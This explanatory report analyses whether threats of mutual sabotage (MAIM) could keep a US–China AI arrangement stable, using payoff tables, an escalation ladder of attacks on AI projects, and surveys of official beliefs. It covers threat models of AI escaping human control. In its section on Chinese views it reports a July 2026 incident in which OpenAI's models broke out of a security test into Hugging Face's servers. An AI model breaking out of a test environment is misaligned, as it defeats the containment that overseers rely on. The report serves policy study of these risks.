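# Can the threat of mutual sabotage keep a US–China AI arrangement stable if each side still believes the first to reach AGI wins?

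## The proposal and the argument to be tested

Mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, is a proposed form of deterrence between states that develop advanced AI. Each state is supposed to refrain from seeking dominance through AI because it expects its rivals to sabotage the attempt. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) introduced the idea in March 2025 in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper on AI and national security. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. They took the name, and part of the reasoning, from mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War.

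The idea applies most directly to the United States and China, the two countries leading AI development. An arrangement between them here means any tacit or written understanding under which both hold back from a bid for superintelligence. MAIM offers a way for them to do so without the shared view of what AI will do and why a bid is dangerous that an arrangement would otherwise seem to need. A government that expects sabotage to wreck its project has a reason to hold back even if it privately believes that whoever gets there first wins everything.

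### AGI, superintelligence and the belief that the first one there wins

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, though definitions differ in how much they require. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines it as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, while *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) requires this level of performance in every cognitive capacity and domain. Rendall and colleagues report that many people now expect AGI within a decade and that a few maintain it already exists.

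Superintelligence is AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues base their strategy on superintelligence and avoid the term AGI because they find it too vague to be useful. An AI system could alarm a defence ministry and still not count as AGI because it cannot fold clothes or drive a car.

The link between the two is an intelligence recursion, their term for fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems design their successors. AI that only assists human researchers, as it does today, does not qualify. They imagine a developer running ten thousand copies of an AI that does world-class AI research at a hundred times human speed. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into one year. If each generation also shortened the time to the next, the recursion could turn into what researchers call an intelligence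 explosion.

In most technologies, a follower who is a few months behind catches up, but during a recursion the leader might pull away so fast that the follower never does. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has written that a temporary lead could become a durable advantage in this way.

The winner-take-all belief is that the first state to reach AGI or superintelligence gains a lasting and decisive advantage over all others. In the reasoning Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe, AGI would automate most or all labour, large numbers of AGI systems working together would speed up economic and technological progress, and superiority in those fields would lead to military superiority. The state would then have what the philosopher Nick Bostrom named a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025)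 argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a state with sole access to superhuman scientists and engineers could field new weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and might even find a way to neutralise its rivals' nuclear arsenals.

The belief that the first to reach AGI wins is easy to document in Washington. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race to AGI and acquire it. The US government's 2025 AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title. Rendall and colleagues quote President Donald Trump: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" There is less evidence that the Chinese government holds the belief, and Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. This report examines the case in which both governments hold it, since that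 is the hardest case for any arrangement.

A small payoff table shows why this is so hard. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use it to set out the pro-racing view, which they then reject. The version here replaces their two unnamed agents with the US and China, and a higher number means that the country prefers that outcome.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | US 3, China 3 | US 0, China 4 |
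| US races | US 4, China 0 | US 2, China 2 |

Only the order of the numbers matters. If China holds back, the United States gets 3 by holding back too and 4 by racing, so it races. If China races, the United States gets 0 by holding back and 2 by racing, so it still races. China reasons the same way, and both end up with 2 although both would have preferred 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the standard game-theory example of two parties whose separate interests lead them to a result neither wants.

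If both governments keep an arrangement to hold back, each gets 3. But each has two reasons to break it. It hopes to win alone (4 instead of 3), and it fears being the only one that kept its word (0 instead of 2). Signing a document doesn't change these payoffs, so as long as both governments believe the winner takes all, each has reason to cheat and to suspect the other of cheating.

Governments and companies already argue over this choice in public. *AIpocalypse Now* (Ferguson, 2026) quotes Amodei's call to slow the pace at which companies improve their models and to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible. In the same month, September 2026, Trump acknowledged a need for some regulation but played down the need for checks on AI and did not want to cede the American lead to China (PBS News, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). Within days he called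 efforts to limit the technology part of a "SICK conspiracy" (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026).

### Denial, punishment and the nuclear model

To deter someone is to make an act less attractive by attaching a bad consequence to it. The red line is the act that the threat is meant to prevent and that would trigger the response. Strategists distinguish two kinds of consequence, and *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, gives a standard example of each.

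Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it likely to fail. For example, a country can arm a threatened ally so that an invader is less likely to take the ally's territory. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm beyond making the act fail. Economic sanctions can leave an invader worse off for having tried, even if the invasion succeeds.

Mutual assured destruction is the most extreme form of deterrence by punishment. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each built nuclear forces that could survive a surprise attack and strike back. This second-strike capability meant that whichever side launched first would also be destroyed. Neither side could stop the other's missiles, and deterrence depended on both remaining vulnerable, so they agreed in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 to limit their own defences. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett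 and Scher, 2025) cites that treaty as an example of the effort that went into keeping nuclear deterrence stable.

A threat of denial deters only to the extent that the other side expects to be stopped, whereas a threat of punishment can deter even if it does nothing to obstruct the act.

### What Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose

The proposal begins with a state that watches a rival approach superintelligence. If the rival's project succeeds technically, the result is bad for the watching state whether or not the rival keeps control of the system. A rival that keeps control can use the system to dominate everyone else, an outcome Hendrycks and colleagues call a strategic monopoly on power. If the rival loses control, the system endangers all states, including the one that built it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* describes this dilemma and concludes that rivals would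 threaten or carry out sabotage.

A state has grounds to interfere whether it fears domination by a rival it thinks competent or an accident caused by one it thinks reckless. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a recursion strengthens the fear of an accident, because the AI systems would have broad freedom to design their successors with very little human supervision. Even the rival's own allies would then have reason to be alarmed.

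The means of interference form an escalation ladder, a sequence of steps from mild to severe:

- Espionage comes first. Intelligence agencies find out what the rival is building and where.
- Covert sabotage follows. Insiders tamper with training data, with a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) or with chip factories, and hackers quietly degrade a training run so that the finished system disappoints.
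- Overt cyberattacks make no attempt at concealment. Their targets include the cooling systems of data centres and the power plants that supply them.
- Physical strikes on data centres are the next step, although Hendrycks and colleagues think that states would probably not need them.
- Broader hostilities stand at the top, with threats against assets that have nothing to do with AI.

In the proposal, a "maiming attack" is any attack on a rival's AI project, from corrupting a training run to launching a missile. MIRI gives two reasons for escalating step by step. The target has a chance to back down before the attacks escalate further, and the attacker, who cannot know beforehand how well the milder methods work, finds out whether it needs stronger ones. The same critique points out that the escalation ladder mixes the two kinds of deterrence. Most of it is deterrence by denial, since the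 aim is to make the project fail, but attacks on assets unrelated to AI are deterrence by punishment.

The proposal's main red line is the intelligence recursion, which Hendrycks has described as thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. Hendrycks and Khoja reject "AGI" as a threshold because the term means too little to shape what a rival expects. Not every AI project is a target, so states can hold back as MAIM requires and still compete a great deal below the red line. *Superintelligence Strategy* itself combines deterrence with two other policies: keeping dangerous AI out of the hands of terrorists and building national strength through AI, including domestic chip manufacturing.

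In the payoff table, a country whose rival races can only submit or race as well. MAIM adds a third option, sabotaging the rival's project. If that option is real, each country has less reason to fear being the only one to hold back. Each also has less hope of winning alone, since a country that races alone will probably not get the payoff of 4.

Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that MAIM already describes the strategic situation of the AI powers, because destabilising AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage. They consider it the default, whether or not anyone has adopted it as a policy. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore hold that its minimal forms need no new treaty. Barnett and Scher, who also work at MIRI, discuss much the same situation under the name "Threat of Sabotage". They allow that it may be a default, but are very unsure how likely or how stable it would be. In their scenario,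 governments restrain their own AI projects to avoid provoking an attack, so AI progress stalls even without international cooperation. They cite as precedents the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme, and American cyber operations against North Korea's.

Deterrence through mutual sabotage can be dangerous even if it arises by default, so the 2025 paper recommends measures to keep it stable, such as agreeing on the steps of the escalation ladder, opening AI facilities to inspection and placing data centres far from cities.

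The idea of bombing data centres to hold back AI predates MAIM. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, called in *Time* magazine for an international moratorium on frontier AI development, and wrote that the signatories should be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if a country outside the agreement broke its terms. As MIRI notes, this assumes that outsiders can detect and interrupt some level of AI progress before anyone builds a system smarter than humans. MAIM makes the same assumption, but while Yudkowsky wanted an agreement first and force to back it up, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang start with the force that states already have and hope it will lead to restraint.

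### Retaliation after the fact, prevention before it

MAIM differs from mutual assured destruction more than its name suggests. A nuclear deterrent threatens to destroy an attacker in retaliation, whereas MAIM threatens to stop a rival's AI project before it is finished. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge this difference, and offer American action against Iran's nuclear programme as a closer parallel than the Cold War standoff. They speak of "preemption", a word that strategists usually keep for a strike against an enemy who is about to attack. A maiming attack is better described as preventive, since it is made now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later.

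Other differences follow from this one. A threat to retaliate depends on forces that can survive a first strike, but a state that threatens a maiming attack doesn't need such forces for this purpose, because it would strike first. It also matters less whether the victim can identify the attacker. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the risk of sabotage discourages a project even if nobody can trace the saboteur, while a nuclear power must know whom to retaliate against.

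The timing also differs from nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power can wait until it is attacked and then retaliate, but a state that waits until its rival has a working superintelligence may have waited too long, because on the winner-take-all view the new system could defeat any response. The threatening state therefore has to sabotage the project before it succeeds. It must decide to do so based on evidence of what work inside a data centre is about to produce, rather than in response to an act of war.

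MAIM also has a more modest aim than mutual assured destruction, which has to prevent nuclear war for as long as the weapons exist. Hendrycks and Khoja intend MAIM to hold off destabilising projects for some years, until states can move to a more verifiable form of deterrence.

### The argument

MIRI lists seven conditions for deterrence to succeed. The deterred state must be unable to take the unwanted act without crossing the red line, and the threatener must be able to monitor that line and communicate it clearly. The threatener's capability and will must be credible. The threatened harm must exceed the possible gain, and the deterred state must respond to incentives.

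These conditions describe one state deterring another. Under MAIM, the United States and China each deter the other, so every condition has to hold in both directions. Mutual threats may also tempt either side to strike first in a crisis, before the other can cripple its projects. Strategists call a standoff without this temptation "crisis stable", and an argument for MAIM has to include crisis stability among its premises.

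A "bid" here is an attempt to reach superintelligence before the other side does. The case for a US–China arrangement that rests on the threat of sabotage runs as follows.

1. Each side expects the other to treat a bid as intolerable. The reason may be fear of domination, fear of an AI beyond anyone's control, or both.
2. For each side, the expected loss from a bid outweighs the expected prize. The loss includes the project itself and whatever further harm the other side might inflict.
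3. Sabotage can stop a project, or at least delay it long enough to take away the point of the bid.
4. The side that makes the threat would carry it out, even against a rival with nuclear weapons.
5. Each side can see the other's bid in time to act.
6. The standoff does not itself reward striking first.

An arrangement can therefore hold even if Washington and Beijing both still believe that the first to reach AGI wins. Each will hold back because it expects the other to stop it from getting there.

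## Which beliefs the two sides must share, and which they need not

The argument first assumes that each side expects the other to treat a bid for superintelligence as intolerable. This assumption is about what leaders think, so it can be wrong even if superintelligence is as dangerous as Hendrycks and colleagues suppose. Chinese leaders might not see an American project as a threat, or they might see it as one but fail to make that clear to Washington. The two governments can disagree about much else, including whether anyone could control a superintelligence, without weakening the threat of sabotage.

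### Beliefs about AI, about the rival and about vulnerability

Leaders hold beliefs about how capable AI will become, how fast, and whether the first country to get there gains a lasting advantage. Deterrence depends on the gap they expect between the two countries. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, give several reasons to expect a small gap. Capabilities may keep advancing without a sudden jump, a country that has fallen behind could steal the leader's model weights, and nuclear forces could probably be hardened enough to survive an AI-enabled first strike. A leader who finds these reasons convincing has little cause to risk a war over a rival's data centre.

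Leaders also hold beliefs about what the rival believes. Suppose China's leaders have privately resolved to sabotage any American intelligence recursion, while American leaders think China is not paying attention. The United States goes ahead, undeterred by a resolve it does not know about, and the sabotage comes as a surprise. Conversely, if American leaders overestimate Chinese alarm, they may hold back from a project that China would never have attacked.

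Finally, each government has a view of its own vulnerability to sabotage. American leaders who trust the defences of their data centres will discount Chinese alarm, however sincere. The threat will deter them only if they think China both wants to wreck the project and is able to.

The two sides need not fear the same thing. China's leaders might fear American domination and think talk of uncontrollable AI is exaggerated, while American leaders might fear that a careless Chinese laboratory would lose control of its system. Each government would then threaten the other for a reason the other considers mistaken, but both threats could still deter. Hendrycks and colleagues hold that a state should expect an attack if any rival finds its project unacceptable, so one alarmed government is enough to put a project at risk.

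The two sides don't need to trust each other either. A threat of sabotage can work between governments that expect the worst of each other, and distrust even gives them more reason to make one. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia. In CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*, analysts warn that the two countries have to overcome their distrust before it is too late, which is sound advice for an agreement that rests on promises.

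MAIM requires each government to believe the other's threats, though it can doubt the other's promises. Distrust can still be a problem, because Washington may take a Chinese threat for a bluff. Wildeford and Delaney argue that low trust between the two countries makes it harder for either to convince the other that it means what it says.

### Why the threat has to be common knowledge

According to Hendrycks and colleagues, MAIM can stabilise relations without long treaty negotiations because states need only "collectively recognize their strategic situation". They set a stricter condition for keeping the standoff stable: each side's readiness to carry out a maiming attack must be common knowledge, meaning that both sides know of it, know that the other knows, and so on.

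The "and so on" has practical consequences. If Washington knows that China is ready to sabotage an American recursion, that may be enough to deter Washington from starting one. But if Beijing is unsure whether Washington knows, Chinese leaders may feel that they have to stage an attack to make their resolve clear. That reason for an attack disappears once Beijing knows that Washington has understood. And if American leaders know that Beijing knows this, they will realise that Beijing would read a recursion as open defiance rather than ignorance, so they have a reason to explain any large project that might be mistaken for one.

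Hendrycks and colleagues are mainly concerned with what happens after an attack. A government whose data centre suffers a cyberattack should be able to recognise it as only an attempt to stop an AI project. If it mistakes the attack for the start of a war, it may escalate needlessly.

Governments cannot reason through an endless chain of this kind, but a public statement can largely replace that reasoning, because everyone hears it and can see that the others have heard it too. Wildeford and Delaney think this has not happened yet. The nuclear powers understood that a first strike would bring devastating retaliation, but few people in government understand MAIM, and Wildeford and Delaney doubt that one paper will change this.

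Vocabulary adds to the difficulty. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" and giving regulators 60 days to define it, as ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports. China's foreign ministry had already said that it "attaches importance" to Trump's use of the term, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). If American officials call all AI "super intelligence", they will no longer know which projects are in danger when China warns against a bid for superintelligence. A warning that names an activity, such as fully autonomous AI research, avoids this problem.

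### Four combinations of belief

The winner-take-all belief makes a government more tempted to bid, because reaching AGI first looks more attractive, and readier to sabotage, because a rival's success looks more frightening. How tempted American leaders are to bid therefore depends on their own beliefs, but the threat of sabotage that restrains them depends on what Chinese leaders believe. The table shows the four possible combinations, leaving aside for now any fear of losing control of AI.

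| Who holds the winner-take-all belief | US temptation to bid | Chinese readiness to sabotage a US bid | Chinese temptation to bid | US readiness to sabotage a Chinese bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Only the US | Strong | Weak | Weak | Strong |
| Only China | Weak | Strong | Strong | Weak |
| Neither | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak |

If both governments believe that the first to reach AGI wins, the temptation to race ahead and the threat of sabotage both grow. An agreement that rests on promises is then hardest to sustain, but premise 1 is most secure, because each side can infer the other's alarm from its own. Whether the threat outweighs the temptation is a separate question that depends on how much the winner stands to gain.

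If neither government believes that the first to reach AGI wins, there is little to deter. Companies in both countries would still compete, and one might start recursive self-improvement to make money, but neither government would see this as a bid for dominance.

The arrangement is in danger when only one side believes that the first to reach AGI wins. If only the United States believes this, it has a strong reason to try to get there first, while China sees no reason to deter it by threatening sabotage. Chinese leaders might regard the American project as a waste of money, or as research they can copy later.

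China's leaders might also come to share the American belief halfway through an American attempt at recursive self-improvement, when it is too late for a threat to deter and they can only attack or submit. American leaders, judging Chinese projects by their own belief, might mistake an ordinary research programme for a bid to reach AGI first and sabotage it. Beijing, seeing nothing in the programme worth attacking, would look for a more sinister explanation for the sabotage. If only China held the belief, the roles would be reversed.

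Even if China doubts that the first to reach AGI wins, fear of an accident can give it a reason to interfere. Fear of losing control also has an advantage over the winner-take-all belief, because it makes a government both more willing to stop a rival and less eager to build AGI itself. That reluctance has limits. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that officials in a close race might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind.

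### The Manhattan Trap

Some opponents of a race argue that the winner-take-all belief is a reason not to race. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) grant the two assumptions behind the case for an American race to superintelligence and ask what else they imply. One is that superintelligence gives its first developer a decisive military advantage, enough to undermine a rival's nuclear deterrent. The other is that states are rational and well informed and put their own survival first.

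The first danger they derive is war. If superintelligence could neutralize China's nuclear deterrent, Chinese leaders would see an American project as a threat to their state's existence. They might risk a limited cyber or conventional attack, hoping the United States would not respond with nuclear weapons. The second danger is losing control of the AI. A project could gain a decisive advantage only if its capabilities grew extremely fast, since slow growth would give rivals time to catch up or intervene. But fast growth would leave little time to develop methods of control. The third danger is that even a controlled superintelligence would give the few people in charge of it overwhelming power at home, which might end the liberal democracy an American project was meant to defend.

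Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war with China, and reject them all. China might not have "woken up" to superintelligence, but then there would be no Chinese project to beat and no reason to race. The United States might keep its project secret, but energy use, supply chains and the movements of researchers would probably reveal it. Or China might hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would have to be so close that the United States would have no lead to use for safety.

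China may not yet believe that the first to reach AGI wins. The answer offered for that case holds only if American leaders race solely out of fear of China and are right about what China is doing. They might wrongly think that China is racing, or they might want dominance for its own sake. The dangerous case, in which only one side believes that the first to reach AGI wins, therefore remains possible.

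Katzke and Futerman conclude that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma and not a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does, and races only if it expects the other to race. With the United States and China as the two players, their illustrative numbers look like this:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | US 10, China 10 | US 0, China 2 |
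| US races | US 2, China 0 | US 1, China 1 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 10 by also holding back and only 2 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Both holding back and both racing are therefore stable outcomes (Nash equilibria), because neither side gains by changing course alone. The choice between them depends on how likely each side thinks the other is to hold back. If the United States puts that probability at *p*, it can expect 10*p* from holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing, so holding back is better once *p* exceeds one ninth, or about 11 percent. Leaders who fear a race less need more confidence that the other side will hold back. If mutual restraint were worth only 3 instead of 10, the United States would need to be more than 50 percent sure.

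Another of their examples shows how a threat of sabotage could change a government's decision. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad. A government concerned only with survival would go ahead, because 10 percent is less than 20. But if it were confident of stopping two out of three Chinese attempts by sabotage, the 20 percent would fall to about 7, and holding back would be safer. Katzke and Futerman rely on verification rather than sabotage for this confidence.

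Self-interest can thus favour restraint even among states that believe the first to reach AGI wins. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. The weak point of *The Manhattan Trap* is its assumption that states want above all to survive. Leaders who want to win may prefer racing while the other side holds back to mutual restraint, which would return them to the prisoner's dilemma. Wildeford and Delaney note that the United States may not want to give up a possible bid for dominance.

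### What Americans in government and the laboratories believe

American leaders state the winner-take-all belief openly, and Trump also scorns the idea that AI could escape control. In September 2026, just after a summit with Xi Jinping, he said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and compared fears of catastrophe to other supposed hoaxes such as climate change. He also ruled out working with China on the technology: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (ChinaTechNews, *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026).

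The prospect of a Chinese victory alarms Washington. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) predicted that American economic and military dominance would "evaporate" if China gained a decisive advantage in AI. *Red Lines* (June 2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, described China's advanced AI systems as a serious and growing threat to national security. Beijing therefore has good reason to expect that the United States would not tolerate a Chinese attempt to reach AGI first.

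The heads of the American AI labs hold a different mixture of beliefs. In 2024 Amodei called for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and wrote of an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Katzke and Futerman cite this as the kind of statement that gives China and Russia clear reason to worry. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has discussed AI that does a decade's worth of research in a year or a month. Yet the Associated Press reported that when Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed.

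In January 2025, the day after attending Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang ran a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Less than two months later, Wang co-authored the MAIM strategy, which is supposed to stop any country from winning outright. Chinese analysts who read both could reasonably wonder which reflects American intentions.

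### What Chinese officials and laboratory leaders believe

In China, the fear of losing control of AI is easier to document than the winner-take-all belief. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes a September 2024 AI safety framework, drawn up under the guidance of China's internet regulator, that did not rule out future AI acquiring resources, copying itself and competing with humans for control. A revised version a year later added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. In July 2026 Xi told a conference in Shanghai that AI must always remain under human control and, as quoted in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, called for early-warning and emergency-response systems.

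*Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, went further in November 2026. Qing (2026) wrote in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the real challenges of global AI governance") that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing warned that in an intelligence explosion, AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and even threaten human survival, and that no country could contain such risks alone. The journal's website repeated the warning eleven days later in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (Qiushi, 2026).

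The China analyst Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports his judgement along with some reasons for caution. Readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, it does not call for slowing down, and some Chinese readers understand the phrase translated as "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of intelligence. In addition, the danger Qing describes is an AI with goals of its own, whereas the winner-take-all belief is about a rival state in full control of an obedient superintelligence.

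One commentary on the *Qiushi* website does express alarm about American developers in particular. Zhong (2026), in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who should take the blame if AI gets out of control?"), discusses an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's models broke out of a security test and into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Zhong blames the American preference for market-led development with little attention to safety. Such fear of a reckless rival could lead China to interfere with an American project even if it doubted that the winner takes all.

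Zhong draws a different conclusion, calling for laws, monitoring and emergency response, and opposing countries that put their own security above that of others. The commentary does not discuss MAIM, but a government that took this principle seriously would find it awkward to endorse threats of sabotage in public, whatever its security services were preparing. Qing also asks for cooperation on governance, and complains that export controls and exclusive groups of countries have eroded trust between the great powers.

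Chen Yixin, who runs China's main civilian intelligence agency as Minister of State Security, takes American AI seriously, but his worries are more about what hostile users can do with AI than about what a later system might become. In April 2026 he listed the great-power technology contest among six kinds of threat to China and pointed to the use of AI in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran, according to Trivium China (2026). In September he warned that advanced American models, among them Anthropic's Mythos, could endanger China's critical information infrastructure. His essay that month put social stability first and cyberthreats second, and did not mention human extinction, according to Catherine Thorbecke's Straits Times column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026).

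Other Chinese commentators doubt the premise of a race. According to ChinaTechNews, the scholar Jiang Yuhao argues that enormous spending on AI has brought few productivity gains outside the technology sector. In its introduction to a translation of Di, *China's AI Strategy* describes the American pursuit of superintelligence as a costly and risky bet and says Di considers China's AI industry more resilient. A China specialist interviewed in the podcast episode *China's Not the Problem. We Are* also contrasts the American focus on AGI and superintelligence with a "quite different" Chinese approach.

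It is harder to tell what the leaders of Chinese laboratories believe. Zhipu, one of the country's main AI developers, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence. If so, they could cause dangerous misunderstandings. A plan for fully self-training models comes close to MAIM's main red line, and an American analyst might see it as a bid for dominance while the company sees it as ordinary engineering.

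On this evidence, the two countries are closest to the case in which only the United States holds the winner-take-all belief, except that Beijing also fears an accident. Premise 1 is well supported in one direction, because a Chinese bid would alarm Washington and Beijing can tell. In the other direction, it rests largely on the Chinese fear of losing control of AI, which official texts have so far linked to governance, not sabotage.

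Washington would also have to believe that fear of losing control of AI could drive China to attack, and each side has reasons to dismiss the other's warnings. Cowhig (2026) translates a report from the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* on three Anthropic researchers who fear that uncontrolled AI could destroy humanity within the decade, so the American warnings reach Chinese readers. But within days the same newspaper attacked Anthropic's call for a slowdown as a "Cold War" tactic, according to a headline in The Straits Times, while Trump blamed such warnings on unnamed "negative forces". An American president who considers this fear a hoax at home may not believe that it would lead China to attack.

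### Whether leaders would recognise the danger in time

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that either government would become as alarmed as MAIM requires. Leaders see AI training as normal and legitimate, and missile strikes on data centres as unacceptable. To reverse that judgement, they would have to be sure enough that superintelligence gives a decisive advantage to risk a war over it. A leader who gives the theory, say, a one-in-three chance of being true may prefer to wait.

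Hendrycks and Khoja reply that national security establishments don't need such a conviction to begin. Intelligence agencies spy on rival technology and military hackers prepare attacks on it even when little is at stake, because that is their job. Many American analysts already understand the strategic importance of AI, and Hendrycks and Khoja think we should assume that Chinese analysts understand it just as well. They also expect norms to change as the danger becomes clearer, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

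This shows that both sides will probably have plans for sabotage, but not that their leaders would use them, since an agency can prepare an option without convincing the president to choose it. The reply's claim about China is also an assumption. Chen's essays give it some support, but they are about the misuse of existing models, not recursive self-improvement.

In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist Karl Mueller argues that the pace of progress towards AGI and its real effects matter less for stability than what decision-makers believe about them. China's leaders might have no interest in attacking American AI. They might choose to be a "fast follower" that lets the United States reach AGI first and then puts the technology to better use, or they might doubt that Washington could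 control AGI built by a private laboratory. In either case, they would gain little from an attack and more from espionage.

In another chapter of the same volume, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI will not overturn nuclear deterrence. He reasons that a state could not test a disarming first strike under real conditions, and that its target could respond with decoys, random movements of its forces and other means of delivery. If Fearon is right, the military part of the winner-take-all belief is false, and a sceptical China would be in less danger from an American bid than believers suppose. But if both governments held this false belief, they would still threaten each other. Those threats could still deter, but they could also lead to an attack meant to prevent a domination that was never possible.

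Mueller therefore advises the leading country not to oversell AGI's military potential while its rival feels insecure. This advice is in tension with MAIM, which depends on the rival being alarmed. If both governments lowered their expectations of AGI, each would have less reason to bid for dominance. But if American restraint in public calmed only Beijing, while leaders in Washington still hoped to win, Washington would still be tempted to bid and Beijing's threat of sabotage would be weaker. Mueller also points out that Washington has little influence over these expectations compared with the companies, which attract investment by raising them.

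## Whether losing a project outweighs the hope of winning

The risk of sabotage by an alarmed rival deters a government only if it makes a bid for AI supremacy look worse than holding back. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, MAIM's proponents write only that states which expect sabotage "may be deterred" from seeking supremacy. Whether they will be depends on how much they would gain by winning, how much they would lose by failing, and how likely the rival is to stop them.

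### A threshold for deterrence

Suppose a government values the arrangement at S, winning at W, and a bid that its rival sabotages at F. It thinks the rival will stop a bid with probability *q*. On average a bid is then worth *q*F + (1 − *q*)W, and the government holds back only if S is larger. Rearranged, the condition is

*q* > (W − S)/(W − F).

The numbers in the table are illustrative, since nobody has measured what superintelligence is worth to leaders in Washington or Beijing.

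| Situation | S | W | F | *q* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest prize | 50 | 100 | 30 | 71% |
| Enormous prize | 50 | 1,000 | 30 | 98% |
| Sabotage merely restores the arrangement | 50 | 100 or 1,000 | 50 | 100% (impossible) |
| Enormous prize, with punishment | 50 | 1,000 | −400 | 68% |

Stated as odds, the condition is that the odds of the rival stopping the bid must exceed the ratio of what the government would gain by winning (W − S) to what it would lose by failing (S − F). With the modest prize, the government stands to gain 50 or lose 20, so odds above 5 to 2 will deter it. With the enormous prize, it stands to gain 950 and still lose only 20, so the odds must exceed 47.5 to 1.

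The probability *q* depends on the later premises of the argument, because the rival has to notice the bid, decide to act and succeed. If each step has a 90 percent chance once the previous one has happened, the rival stops the bid 73 percent of the time. That is barely enough for the modest prize and far too little for the enormous one, which would need more than 99 percent at every step. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), gives a probability of only about 70 percent to the first premise of its own version of the argument, which concerns how well China comes to understand what advanced AI could do. If American leaders agreed with that estimate, even flawless Chinese sabotage would leave *q* at 70 percent, just short of the lowest threshold for a threat without punishment.

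The two governments can deter each other without trust, but distrust makes the arrangement even harder to keep stable. It lowers S, the value a government expects from an arrangement that its rival may be secretly breaking. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026), an American think tank, argues that China's Communist Party would make sure nobody in China obeyed AI limits, and that because China is behind, it gains by slowing everyone else down while it speeds up. The institute compares this to German conduct under the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet conduct under Cold War arms control.

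Suppose an American leader who finds this persuasive sees a one-in-five chance that China is cheating and will win, an outcome worth 0 to the United States. An arrangement worth 50 if both sides keep it is then worth 40, and the threshold for the modest prize rises from 71 to 86 percent. If a sabotaged United States would be just as exposed to Chinese cheating, F should also fall in proportion, from 30 to 24, and the threshold would rise to 79 percent instead.

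### When failing costs no more than stopping

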